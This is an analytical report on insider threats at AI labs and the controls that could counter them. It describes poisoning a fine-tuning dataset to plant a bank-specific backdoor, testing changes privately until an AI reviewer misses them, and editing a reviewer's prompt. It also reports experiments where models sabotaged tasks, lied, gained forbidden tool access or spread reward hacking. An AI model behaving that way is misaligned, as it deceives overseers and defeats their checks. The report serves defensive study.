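An employee can change how a chatbot behaves without changing the model's weights by editing its system prompt, the developer's written instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This takes minutes and needs no training run. In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI twice said that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without permission.

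In February, users who asked Grok to reveal its instructions found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI. He said the employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help, and that the company had reversed it. If his account is right, the change was a serious lapse but probably not fraud, because the employee seems not to have deceived anyone.

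On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and users noticed within hours. xAI said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke company policy, and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for prompt changes.

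In February the engineer had apparently needed nobody's approval. By May xAI had a review process, but at least one person could bypass it. The company promised to add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the prompts for outsiders to inspect. It did not name the person responsible for the May change or explain how they had avoided review, so outsiders cannot tell whether a junior employee exploited a technical gap or a senior one overrode the process.

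Users caught both changes because the effects were easy to see. An instruction that subtly altered Grok's answers to a few people, or on one obscure subject, could have lasted much longer.

### Leaks through customers and contractors

An insider can work for a customer rather than for the AI company itself. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the weights of an unfamiliar language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. People who tested it noticed that it performed suspiciously like a model from Mistral, a French AI company. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked the model.

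Mistral had given the customer the weights themselves, so it could no longer control who copied them. It did have one detective control, because Mensch said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace where a file came from but can't recover it. Instead of demanding that the website remove the files, Mensch suggested that the anonymous user might consider crediting Mistral. The company could be relaxed about the leak because the files were a compressed version of an old model, which Mistral had built on top of a free one from Meta.

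Meta had suffered a similar leak in 2023. The company offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The person's identity never became public. In both cases the developer had chosen to share the files, so their secrecy then depended on every recipient.

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software. Anthropic kept the weights and let these organisations use the model through its servers. But Bloomberg reported that month that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed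 the model's online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Members of the group told Bloomberg that they wanted to try new models and had no interest in causing harm. Nobody appears to have taken the weights, so Anthropic could cut off the access, unlike Mistral and Meta once their files had spread.

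But the incident came to light because someone in the group talked to a journalist. The users connected through a vendor that had legitimate reasons to use Anthropic's models, which would have made their activity harder to notice. A company can limit a model to a few approved organisations and still not know everyone who can log in through them.

### Betting on confidential information

Employees can also profit from what they know without copying a file or accessing a model. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people can bet on when an AI company will release its next model. A researcher who knows the launch date can win money from people who do not.

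In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. OpenAI confirmed that its policies prohibit staff from using such information for personal gain. It did not name the person or describe the bets, so it is unclear how much money was involved or how the company found out.

The case links safety decisions to private profit, though it looks minor next to the theft of a model. An evaluator who has bet that a model will launch by the end of the month would lose money if a bad test result delayed the launch. Financial firms deal with such conflicts by making staff disclose their investments and ask for permission to trade. An AI lab would have to extend those rules to betting accounts, which are harder to monitor because some markets let people trade through anonymous cryptocurrency wallets.

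### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

An earlier case at Twitter (now X), which did not involve AI models, shows how a foreign government can use a technology company's employees. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East and North Africa, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. US prosecutors said both men gave information about Twitter users, including critics of the Saudi government, to people working for Saudi Arabia.

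Alzabarah allegedly played a much larger part. According to prosecutors, he looked up private data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, though nothing in his job required it. Twitter's systems let an engineer who maintained the site see users' email addresses and phone numbers, and for months nobody stopped him. The company confronted him in December 2015 and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and was still there when prosecutors charged him in 2019.

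Abouammo stayed in the United States. He had received a luxury watch and at least $300,000 from a Saudi official. When FBI agents visited his home in Seattle in 2018 and asked about the money, he used his computer to create a backdated invoice for $100,000 of consulting and gave it to them. As with Northgate Consulting, the invoice was for services, so nobody could check it against delivered goods. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, money laundering and falsifying a record, among other charges, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. His later appeal to the US Supreme Court challenged where prosecutors could try him for the false invoice, but did not dispute that it was false.

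In contrast, prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with acting for Saudi Arabia, and the Twitter case is not evidence against him. It does show that a state can recruit people in ordinary jobs, since neither Twitter employee was an executive or a security specialist. One worked in media partnerships.

### Which kinds of act are documented?

The public cases are spread unevenly across theft of weights, unauthorised use, secret alteration and falsified records.

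Weights have leaked, but only after a developer shared them with outsiders. There seems to be no public case of an insider stealing the weights of a leading lab's most capable model. The LLaMA leak probably comes closest, since LLaMA was among Meta's best language models at the time, but Meta was already giving it to researchers. Ding stole knowledge that would help a competitor build its own models, and prosecutors allege that Alfozan did something similar. This may be partly because such material is easier to take than weights. PDFs and recordings are tiny compared with a weights file of several terabytes, and many more people have access to them.

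The Mythos incident is the clearest example of unauthorised use. The ByteDance allegations and the changes to Grok are examples of secret alteration, but they were crude compared with the attacks that worry security researchers. The ByteDance intern allegedly made training fail, and the person who changed Grok in May made it bring up one subject in unrelated conversations. No public case involves an insider planting a backdoor or a secret loyalty in a major model.

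Nobody in these cases was proven to have falsified a safety record, although there have been public disputes over benchmark results and safety approvals (covered in a later section). Several of the people created false records to hide something else. Ding arranged the badge scans and signed an untrue statement about deleting files, and Abouammo made a false invoice. People who falsify records to conceal a theft might also falsify a test result, but there is no direct evidence of that in these cases.

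The real number of incidents is almost certainly higher. Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of fraud by large US companies comes to light in normal times. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI labs, but there are reasons to expect them to detect some acts less often. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, and an employee who misuses a model may send it requests that look like ordinary research. The incidents that became public tended to have a conspicuous symptom, such as strange posts on X, a model on a public website or an object behind a television, whereas a well-hidden backdoor would have none.

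Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about the incidents they discover. An announcement can alarm customers and investors, reveal a weakness that others could exploit, or interfere with an investigation. Dismissing the employee quietly avoids these risks. ByteDance confirmed the sabotage about two months after it dismissed the intern, when rumours had already spread, and the public learned of the betting case through a journalist. Criminal charges make more details public, but prosecutors need an identifiable suspect and enough evidence to convict, and many breaches of company policy are not crimes.

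For these reasons, the cases cannot show how often insiders at AI labs commit fraud or which kind is most common. No theft of frontier weights is known, which is mildly reassuring because a stolen model might eventually turn up for sale or in a competitor's product. The lack of known thefts is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen a model and used it in secret.

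## Where does the threat at a lab differ from accounting fraud?

Companies' controls against embezzlement work partly because stealing money leaves less of it behind, the loss can be measured in dollars, and a bank keeps its own record of where the money went. Model weights and safety evaluations lack some of these properties, so several accounting controls are weaker at a lab, and one is nearly useless against theft.

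### A copy leaves nothing missing

If a cashier takes $500 from a till, the end-of-day count comes up $500 short. An engineer who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, with the same size and cryptographic hash, so a nightly check of the lab's storage against its inventory would show no discrepancy. Reconciling assets with records therefore does almost nothing to reveal stolen weights, though comparing hashes can still reveal tampering.

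Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have the same problem. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) examined US rules that made these labs keep inventories of regulated pathogens. A thief needs only one microorganism to start a culture that can grow to large volumes within a day, so a theft can leave the number of vials in the freezer unchanged. The council concluded that counting vials gives a false sense of security, and that labs should instead record which agents they hold, where, who has access and when, and for what purpose. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* still lets inspectors demand a vial-by-vial check.

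An AI lab could follow the council's advice by reconciling its access logs. Someone outside the storage team would check every read of the weights, and every large outgoing transfer, against a list of approved ones. This only works if the logs are complete and the thief cannot edit them.

Reconciliation first detected only 5% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, but losing it still matters because it also forces embezzlers to hide their thefts. Only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment, and in 39% the perpetrator created false paper documents, any of which a reviewer might have spotted. Someone who copies weights has nothing to hide unless the lab logs access.

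Labs may also receive fewer tips. About a third of the tips in the survey came from outside the victim organisation, mostly from customers and suppliers, who may notice a wrong bill or a missing payment. An employee who copies a model takes nothing from anyone outside the lab, so the lab would have to rely more on tips from colleagues.

### One theft may be enough

Accounting fraud usually grows slowly. In ACFE's survey, frauds that lasted six months or less cost a median of $40,000, while those that lasted more than five years cost $1,115,000. A company that catches an embezzler after half a year has still prevented most of the potential loss. Monthly reviews, surprise audits and compulsory holidays work because the embezzler has to keep stealing. A person who steals model weights may need to succeed only once, and a monthly review would at best reveal the theft afterwards. Periodic reviews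 remain useful against an employee who repeatedly misuses a model.

ACFE found that 56% of ordinary fraud victims recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything. Still, a company can insure itself against employee theft, and the loss falls mostly on the company and its owners. An insurer could compensate a lab for a stolen model but could not stop the buyer from running it, and a cyberattack carried out with the model might hurt people with no connection to the lab.

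Stolen nuclear material, like stolen model weights, is hard to get back. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) compares searching for it after it has left a site to looking for a needle in a haystack. Weights are even harder to recover, because the thief can make more copies and there is no radiation to detect. A lab therefore needs to spend more of its effort on prevention than an accounts department does.

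### How small an error can an auditor ignore?

Auditors set a materiality threshold, an amount of money below which an error would be unlikely to change the decisions of someone reading the accounts. For a company that earns $100 million a year, a $20,000 mistake in travel expenses would normally fall well below it. The threshold lets auditors test a sample of transactions and concentrate on the large ones.

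Safety failures have no common unit of measurement like money in accounting. Suppose a lab requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of 100 hacking tasks. A model completes 51, but an evaluator changes two successes to failures. This alters only 2% of the results, yet it exempts the model from the safeguards. An auditor who rechecks ten results chosen at random has only about a 19% chance of including an altered one.

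Nuclear facilities do have a unit to measure, the gram, and a Russian theft shows how an insider can exploit the losses a plant tolerates. In Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview whose title gets his first name wrong, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, described stealing highly enriched uranium in 1992, when inflation was wiping out his salary. The plant accepted losses of around 3% as unavoidable, and Smirnov weighed and accounted for the material himself. By working carefully, he wasted less than 3%, and he took about 1% a month in small glass vials while his colleagues were on smoking breaks.

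According to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, he did this 25 to 30 times. He ended up with about 1.5 kilograms in a jar on his balcony, and the plant's books showed nothing wrong. Police caught him by accident at a railway station when they stopped some neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries.

Smirnov stole small amounts repeatedly, which should have given the plant many chances to catch him. But the plant had nobody independent to check his figures, and he knew how much he could take without causing alarm. A lab that slows outgoing data could likewise force a thief to take weights in pieces, but if its alarm ignores transfers below a certain size, an insider who knows that size can stay under it.

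A lab could rank its models and records by how much harm their theft or falsification might do, instead of using a monetary threshold. The National Research Council recommended something similar for pathogens because it thought that applying the same security rules to more than 80 agents and toxins drew attention away from the most dangerous ones.

### Checking a test result

An auditor can check a company's accounts against statements from its bank, but a safety evaluation may have no comparable outside record. If one team runs the test, stores the output and writes the summary, its records will match even if the team rigged the test. An outsider would learn little by comparing them and would have to repeat the evaluation on the same checkpoint.

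Guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee had this kind of control over their own test results. Bunn and Sagan describe how Wackenhut, which provided the guards, cheated for years in simulated attacks on the site. Its managers told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the mock attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. Several participants said guards had also disabled the sensors in their laser-tag equipment so the system could never record them as shot. The company earned ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses before the Department of Energy's inspector general reported the cheating in 2004. The scores probably matched what happened in the exercises, so an auditor who checked the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

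### Motives other than money

The two most common warning signs in ACFE's survey were living beyond one's means (39% of perpetrators) and financial difficulties (29%). Neither would identify someone who acts from conviction or to help a rival company. Martin and Mercer think insiders recruited and directed by a hostile state or a criminal group could do the most harm. They also note that most known insiders turned against their employer after joining it, which limits what hiring checks can achieve.

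A US biosecurity advisory board, in a report published by NIH (2013), advised against using credit checks to judge who could work with dangerous pathogens. It found no objective way to turn a credit record into a measure of reliability, partly because graduate students and professors have debts for different reasons. An AI lab that employs both recent graduates and millionaires would have the same problem.

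Grudges may be easier to notice than ideology. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 92% of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion or a dispute, and 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague. The study did not count the many people who are demoted and do no harm, so these figures make sabotage look easier to predict than it is. They still suggest that a lab should take complaints seriously, which Bunn and Sagan consider a fairly cheap way to reduce the risk.

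Some insiders seem to have wanted to draw attention to a danger. One allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania to show that it needed better security. An AI researcher with similar motives might leak a model, or falsify an evaluation to make the model look more dangerous than it is. Investors worry mostly about accounts that look too good, but a lab would need to check surprising safety results whether they make a model look safer or more dangerous.

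### What carries over

Weights are easier to protect than many company assets for three reasons. They sit on a limited number of servers, whereas a retailer has cash and stock in every shop. Staff can reach them only through computers, which can log each request. They are also slow to move. A two-terabyte file takes nearly two days to send over a 100-megabit connection, and an egress limit can make that much longer.

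These advantages can weaken. Martin and Mercer point out that employees tend to accumulate access as they change jobs, because nobody cancels their old permissions. Insiders may also be able to see how the organisation is watching them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether he was under investigation.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose going further, with methods from defence and intelligence work. Outside auditors would examine a model in a guarded room without phones or storage devices, or through a laptop that cannot export files. An auditor could still memorise something or copy it by hand, but could not carry out terabytes that way. Volkov and colleagues leave open how much this would slow people down.

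None of this does much to protect the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the highest levels of protection, this would mean isolated buildings and travel restrictions, which many researchers would probably find hard to accept.

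### Are nuclear or biological facilities a better model?

The best-known control in nuclear security is the two-person rule. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), it is meant to prevent a lone person from performing an incorrect or unauthorised act on a nuclear weapon. In missile silos, crews must turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in time, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains.

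In the version of the rule that the National Research Council quotes, both people must be able to recognise a wrong procedure in the task at hand, be positioned to see it, and remain in that position until they leave the area. A manager who approves payments without opening the invoices would not qualify as the second person.

Biologists have been much less keen on requiring a second person. The directors of all the major US highest-containment laboratories argued that this could make the work less safe by adding time pressure and distraction. The National Research Council added that an observer might not recognise a theft, because the movements are subtle and the amount taken can be minute. The advisory board whose report NIH published opposed a federal mandate and left the choice to each institution.

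Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, disagreed. He said in The Scientist's *How to fix biosecurity?* that a two-person rule combined with video surveillance would in all likelihood have prevented the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The US government concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, had sent them, but he died before prosecutors charged him. Ebright may be right that being watched would have deterred Ivins, but nobody can test this.

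At an AI lab, the biologists' objections apply most strongly to everyday research. A reviewer who reads hundreds of changes to training code could miss a harmful one, much as an observer could miss a pipetting slip. The objections matter less for requests to export weights. These should be rare, and they are written down, so the second person can study each one without watching a colleague work.

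Even a good two-person rule fails if both people are under the same pressure. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault, but in 2004 thieves took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. Bunn and Sagan also criticise nuclear planners for assuming that insiders act alone. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries with weapons-usable material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Accountants have more reason to expect collusion, because ACFE found it in 54% of its cases at technology companies.

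No single field is the best guide to controls at an AI lab. Model weights are like pathogens because a thief can multiply them, so counting them is pointless. They are also like bomb-grade uranium because they are expensive to make and only a few sites have them, so strict access control is practical. Safety records are closest to financial accounts, because the danger is a false statement that others rely on.

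The evidence also differs in quality. Bunn and Sagan chose their cases to illustrate mistakes, so the cases cannot show how often a control succeeds. Martin and Mercer concede that there is only limited evidence for many personnel security practices. ACFE has thousands of cases, but few from jobs like those at an AI lab. Its breakdown of losses by department includes 259 frauds by accounting staff and only 15 by people in research and development.

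### Accounting controls and their equivalents at a lab

| Accounting control | Closest equivalent at a lab | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling assets with records | Compare access logs and outgoing data with approved transfers; compare hashes to find tampering | A copy leaves no gap, so everything depends on the log |
| Separation of duties | Different people train a model, store it, test it and sign it off | Few colleagues may know enough to spot a subtle change |
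| Dual approval of payments | Two people approve any export of weights | Little for everyday research, where reviewers see too many changes |
| Three-way match | Match the evaluation report with the raw output and the checkpoint's hash | One team may have produced all three |
| External audit | Outsiders repeat the evaluation | The auditors need access to the model, which creates new insiders |
| Materiality threshold | Rank models and records by potential harm | No common unit, and a tiny change can reverse a decision |
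| Surprise audits and compulsory holidays | Unannounced log reviews; a colleague takes over the work | Too late for a single theft, though useful against repeated misuse |
| Watching for money troubles | Watch for grievances and approaches from outsiders as well | Ideology and coercion may leave no visible sign |
| Tip lines | Channels for staff and contractors to report concerns | Fewer customers or suppliers in a position to notice |
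| Recovery and insurance | Restore a clean checkpoint; cut off unauthorised users | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |

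## How would a lab divide its duties, and can an AI be the second person?

An accounts department can separate duties largely through job descriptions and bank logins. A lab's work happens almost entirely on computers, so the separation has to be enforced by the software that controls who can run which program on which file. In the 1980s, computer scientists started working out how to do this for businesses.

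### The Clark-Wilson model

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published a model of how a computer system could protect business records from fraud and error. Military needs had heavily influenced research on computer security, and the military's main aim was to keep secrets from people without clearance. A business also needs to stop people, including staff authorised to see its accounts, from falsifying them.

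Under the Clark-Wilson model, users can change important data only by running programs that someone has checked. For example, a clerk cannot type a new balance into an account, but can run a program that moves $50 between two accounts and records both sides of the transfer. The model also splits each process into steps and gives each step to a different person. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and refuses anything else. Whoever certifies that a program is safe may not run it, since they could otherwise approve a flawed program and then exploit the flaw.

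At an AI lab, the important data would include weights, training datasets and test results. An evaluator would get the score for a safety report by running a program that someone else had checked, rather than typing it in by hand. The program would load a particular checkpoint, give it the test and record the score. A dishonest evaluator would then have to tamper with the program or its inputs, which is harder than changing a number in a document. But this control relies on the program not changing after the check, and researchers may change their code many times a day.

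### Static and dynamic separation

The simplest way to separate two roles is static separation, where nobody may ever hold both. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, consider it too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to do both jobs. Dynamic separation is looser. In its most useful form, a person may hold both roles but never use both on the same item.

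In their 1990 paper *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, Nash and Poland use a purchasing department to explain the difference between static and dynamic separation. Clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them, and supervisors authorise payment. Static separation would stop an idle purchasing officer from helping the clerks with a backlog. Dynamic separation would let her enter invoices as long as she never verified one she had entered. To enforce this, Nash and Poland suggest giving each invoice a label with space for a name at every step. When someone tries to carry out a step, the computer checks that they have permission for that kind of work and that their name is not already on the label.

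The label also works when people change jobs. Suppose an engineer trains a model in March, then moves to the evaluation team in April and gives up her old permissions. A system that checks only current roles would let her evaluate her own model in May. A system that also checked the model's label would block her, because her name would still be on it.

The US standards agency NIST lists separation of duties as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An organisation has to identify and document the duties that need separating, then set people's access permissions to match. NIST mostly leaves the choice of duties to the organisation, but it says that security staff who manage access should not also manage the audit function. It also warns that one person's conflicting permissions may be in different systems. At a lab, the code, the chips and the stored weights might each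 have their own list of users, and an administrator who checked only one list would miss the conflict.

### Which duties should a lab keep apart?

A training run involves at least eight duties: proposing the run, approving its code and data, launching it, holding the resulting weights, evaluating the model, signing it off, deploying it, and keeping the logs. For pairs of these duties, the table shows whether one person holding both could commit a fraud and hide it, which is the test accountants use.

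| Duties to keep apart | How strictly | What one person could do with both |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a run; approving its code and data | Never for the same run | Add harmful training examples and approve them |
| Proposing or launching a run; evaluating the model | Never for the same model | Choose tests that an altered model will pass |
| Proposing or launching a run; signing off the model | Never for the same model | Clear their own altered model for release |
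| Evaluating a model; signing it off | Never for the same model | Invent a result and then rely on it |
| Signing off a model; deploying it | Never for the same release | Approve a model and release it before anyone can object |
| Holding the weights; launching runs | Never | Copy or replace checkpoints under cover of normal training |
| Holding the weights; evaluating models | Never | Supply a clean checkpoint for testing and keep an altered one for release |
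| Keeping the logs; any other duty | Never | Do any of the above and delete the evidence |

Separation is strictest for the weights and the logs because the people who look after them have standing access, which they could abuse at any time and for any model. The other duties conflict only when one person holds more than one of them on the same run, so a researcher can safely review the dataset for a colleague's run and also propose a run of her own.

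Some duties can go together. The researcher who designs a run is often the best person to start it and watch for problems, and this gives them little extra power if the system can only start the approved version. Reviewing code and later evaluating the same model is a weaker conflict, because a reviewer who missed a problem might hope the tests miss it too, but has much less to hide than the person who introduced it.

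### One fine-tuning run from proposal to release

Suppose a lab wants to fine-tune a model (train it further on a small dataset) to write better software for banks. The researcher in charge, Robin, has taken a bribe to make the model insert a subtle security flaw whenever it works on a particular bank's code.

If the lab has not divided the work, Robin can do every step himself. He writes a proposal for training on 50,000 ordinary programming examples, then mixes in 300 harmful ones. He launches the run and picks the final checkpoint. He chooses the safety tests, and if the model fails one, he can report a score from an earlier checkpoint. He fills in the sign-off form, loads the weights onto the servers, and deletes the record of his last change to the dataset. Like the office manager who paid Northgate Consulting, he leaves a complete and consistent file.

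Suppose the lab divides the work as in the table. Robin can still propose the run and lie about its purpose, but a second researcher has to approve the code and data. If she reads 500 of the examples, chosen at random, she has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. She might not recognise it, since it would look like ordinary, slightly careless code. If Robin needed only 30 harmful examples, the reviewer's chance of seeing one would fall to about 26%.

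When she approves the dataset, the system records its cryptographic hash. Robin may start the run himself, but the launch program compares the code and data with the approved hashes, so he cannot have a clean dataset approved and then train on a different one. The checkpoints go to storage he cannot open, so he cannot copy or replace them.

A separate team then chooses the tests and runs them on the final checkpoint. Robin can no longer invent a score, but the team would probably miss the flaw, because the model writes it only when it sees that one bank's code. The person who signs off would probably miss it too, but they would be relying on results from people who had no part in the training, for a model with a known hash. The deployment software would refuse to load a model with any other hash.

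If the bank discovers the flaw, investigators can use the logs to identify which dataset caused it, who wrote the examples and who approved them. Robin knows this from the start, which may deter him. If it doesn't, his best remaining chance is to disguise the examples well enough to get past one reviewer, so the lab should put most of its extra effort into that review.

### Code review, signed commits and provenance

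Google enforces a similar division for most of its ordinary software, as its *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes. (Borg is the system that runs Google's programs across its data centres.) At least one engineer other than the author must review and approve most changes to the source code, and a system's owners must approve changes to it.

This rule depends on knowing who the author is, so some companies require authors to sign each commit (a saved change to the code) with a private cryptographic key. This makes it hard to submit a change under a colleague's name, unless the colleague's key has been stolen or shared.

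Someone could also get harmless code approved and then run something else. To prevent this, Google's build system builds programs from source code in an isolated environment that employees cannot interfere with. It then issues provenance, a signed certificate that records the source code, the other components, the build settings and the hash of the finished program.

Google's approach contributed to an open standard called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). At SLSA's first build level, a company produces a statement that it built the program as expected. The second level requires a signed statement from a hosted build service, and the third requires that service to resist tampering. A signed build statement is little use if the source code was already malicious, so SLSA (2025) added a second track covering threats in how people write, review and manage source code.

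The last step is Binary Authorization, in which Borg checks a program against its service's policy before starting it. By default, the code and settings must have gone through the normal submission process, which generally includes review. If the program fails the check, Borg withholds the credentials the program needs to reach other services and their data, even if the person trying to start it has permission to deploy software. Changing the policy also requires a review. The edits to Grok's instructions showed why checking settings as well as code matters at an AI lab.

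Google allows an override in an emergency, but the developer has to give a reason. The system saves a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. In effect, the company swaps a preventive control for a detective one until the emergency is over.

A more serious gap for AI labs is the review of machine learning code. Google says the iterative way this code is developed does not lend itself well to human review before deployment. It compensates with other controls but does not describe them. Provenance for programs also leaves out much of what determines a model's behaviour. Robin's code was harmless and his dataset was the problem, so a lab would also need certificates for its data and checkpoints.

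### What Anthropic said it does

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures that the lab introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For the repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, the lab began requiring additional reviews for some code changes and a cryptographic signature on every commit, and it made particular teams responsible for the most critical code. Anthropic was also using the SLSA framework in its build process.

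These rules were sensible but limited. Anthropic did not specify which changes needed extra review, and it said it was still working to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls. The security standard was meant to prevent the theft of weights, so a lab could meet it and still be poorly protected against someone like Robin, who wants to alter a model.

The standard also covered only what Anthropic calls basic insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have such access or can request it. That definition depends on access, not skill, so it would include an ordinary engineer with the right permissions. Anthropic said it would strengthen these protections as it prepared for higher security levels, and its controls may well have changed since.

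### When there are too few people

As Nash and Poland point out, an office may have only one authorised person present at lunchtime. If that person has already handled an item, it must wait for a second person, and staff who cannot wait will break the rules, for example by borrowing a colleague's password. A borrowed password is worse than an open exception, because the records then show that two people handled the item when only one did.

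Their solution is to let a different authorised person redo the earlier step and replace the original name on the label with their own. That person takes over responsibility for the step, which frees the original person to do the later one. This is honest as long as the new person really checks the work.

Requiring two people is difficult when a training run fails at 3 a.m. Thousands of expensive chips sit idle, and perhaps only two engineers understand the part that broke, one of whom is asleep. A reasonable compensating control would let the other engineer make the repair alone, with every command recorded and someone else reviewing the changes the next morning. If the reviewer finds something wrong, the lab can return to the checkpoint from before the repair and lose only a few hours of training. The same arrangement would be a poor way to handle a request to export the weights, because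 the lab couldn't undo the export if the reviewer found a problem.

Labs could also separate experiments from releases. Researchers would try ideas on small models with hardly any review, but nobody could release a model from these runs. To release it, the lab would have to retrain it from reviewed code and data. Google similarly lets development jobs run with fewer controls if they cannot reach sensitive data. A lab could usually afford to repeat a small fine-tuning run but not a pre-training run that cost tens of millions of dollars, so the code and data for pre-training need review before the run starts.

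Expertise is the hardest shortage to fix. A reviewer from another team is more independent but less likely to understand the change. An AI system might help, because it can read code in almost any specialism and is available at any hour.

### When an AI agent does the work

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, to carry out tasks for someone. Labs use agents to write code and increasingly to review it. Most agents act with permissions they get from a person, which can undermine separation of duties in two ways.

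AI agents can make one person appear to be several. Suppose Robin runs two agents, each with its own account. One writes a change to the training data and the other approves it. Software that only checks for two different accounts would accept this as independent review, even though Robin controls both. Simon and Zurko addressed a version of this problem in 1997, arguing that a system should group all the accounts belonging to one user, because the purpose is to separate duties between people. A lab could apply the same principle by treating an agent's approval as the approval of whoever gave it the task.

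The other problem is that when an agent uses Robin's own login, the logs cannot show which of them made a change. Robin could falsely blame the agent for something he did, or be blamed for something it did. NIST warns about the same loss of accountability when several people share an account.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains why this is awkward to fix. Common login standards assume a single user, either a person or a predictable machine, but an agent working for someone is a mixture of the two. A lab could give each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person, with no more access than that person has. The forum also discusses granting permissions only while a task needs them, and keeping auditable records of an agent's inputs, reasons and approvals.

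Someone then has to be responsible for what the agent does. Nash and Poland describe a precedent, a handheld device that financial institutions used to authorise payment messages. Clerks typed in the payments without logging in. Two officers, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team, checked and approved each payment with their own passwords, and were responsible for any mistakes the clerks had made. A lab could treat an agent like one of these clerks and hold the person who approves its work responsible.

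Dual authorisation works for payments because an officer can check an amount and a recipient in seconds, but nobody can check several thousand lines of new training code that quickly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may ignore requests for approval or click through them, which creates the illusion of oversight. The lab can then blame the approver, but it hasn't had a real second check. Labs would do better to ask for fewer approvals and give people time to do each one properly.

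An agent might also cause harm that nobody asked for. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that an AI model with authorised access can pose much the same risk as a human insider. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, lied, or secretly gained access to forbidden tools, but caution that models may not behave this way in ordinary use. Most of the US government rules they examined define an insider as a person, so existing programmes may not cover AI. A lab can avoid this gap by applying its separation of duties to agents too. For example, an agent that helped to train a model should not also evaluate it.

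### Are two copies of one model independent?

An AI reviewer can read every line of every change without getting bored, and nobody can bribe it or threaten its family. But separation of duties works because the second person has their own judgement and their own reasons not to join in a fraud. Two copies of the same model have the same weights, so they may make the same mistakes.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two reviewers each miss a harmful change with probability *p*, and the correlation between their mistakes is *r*. The chance that both miss it is:

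chance that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes and their mistakes are unrelated (*r* = 0), both miss 1%. If *r* is 0.5, both miss 5.5%. If they always miss the same changes (*r* = 1), both miss 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. The correlation for two copies of a model is unknown and would vary with the task and the instructions.

A dishonest insider can lower the odds that an AI reviewer catches a harmful change. Trying to get one past a colleague is risky each time, because the colleague may report it. With an AI reviewer, the insider may be able to test different versions privately on another copy until one gets through. If an insider has already planted a backdoor in the model that reviews code, every copy of that model has the backdoor too.

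The insider could also tamper with the reviewing agent's instructions. If the person who writes a change can edit the agent's prompt or choose its model, they are effectively approving their own work. A lab should treat the agent like a certified program in the Clark-Wilson model, so that the people whose work it checks cannot alter it.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem.

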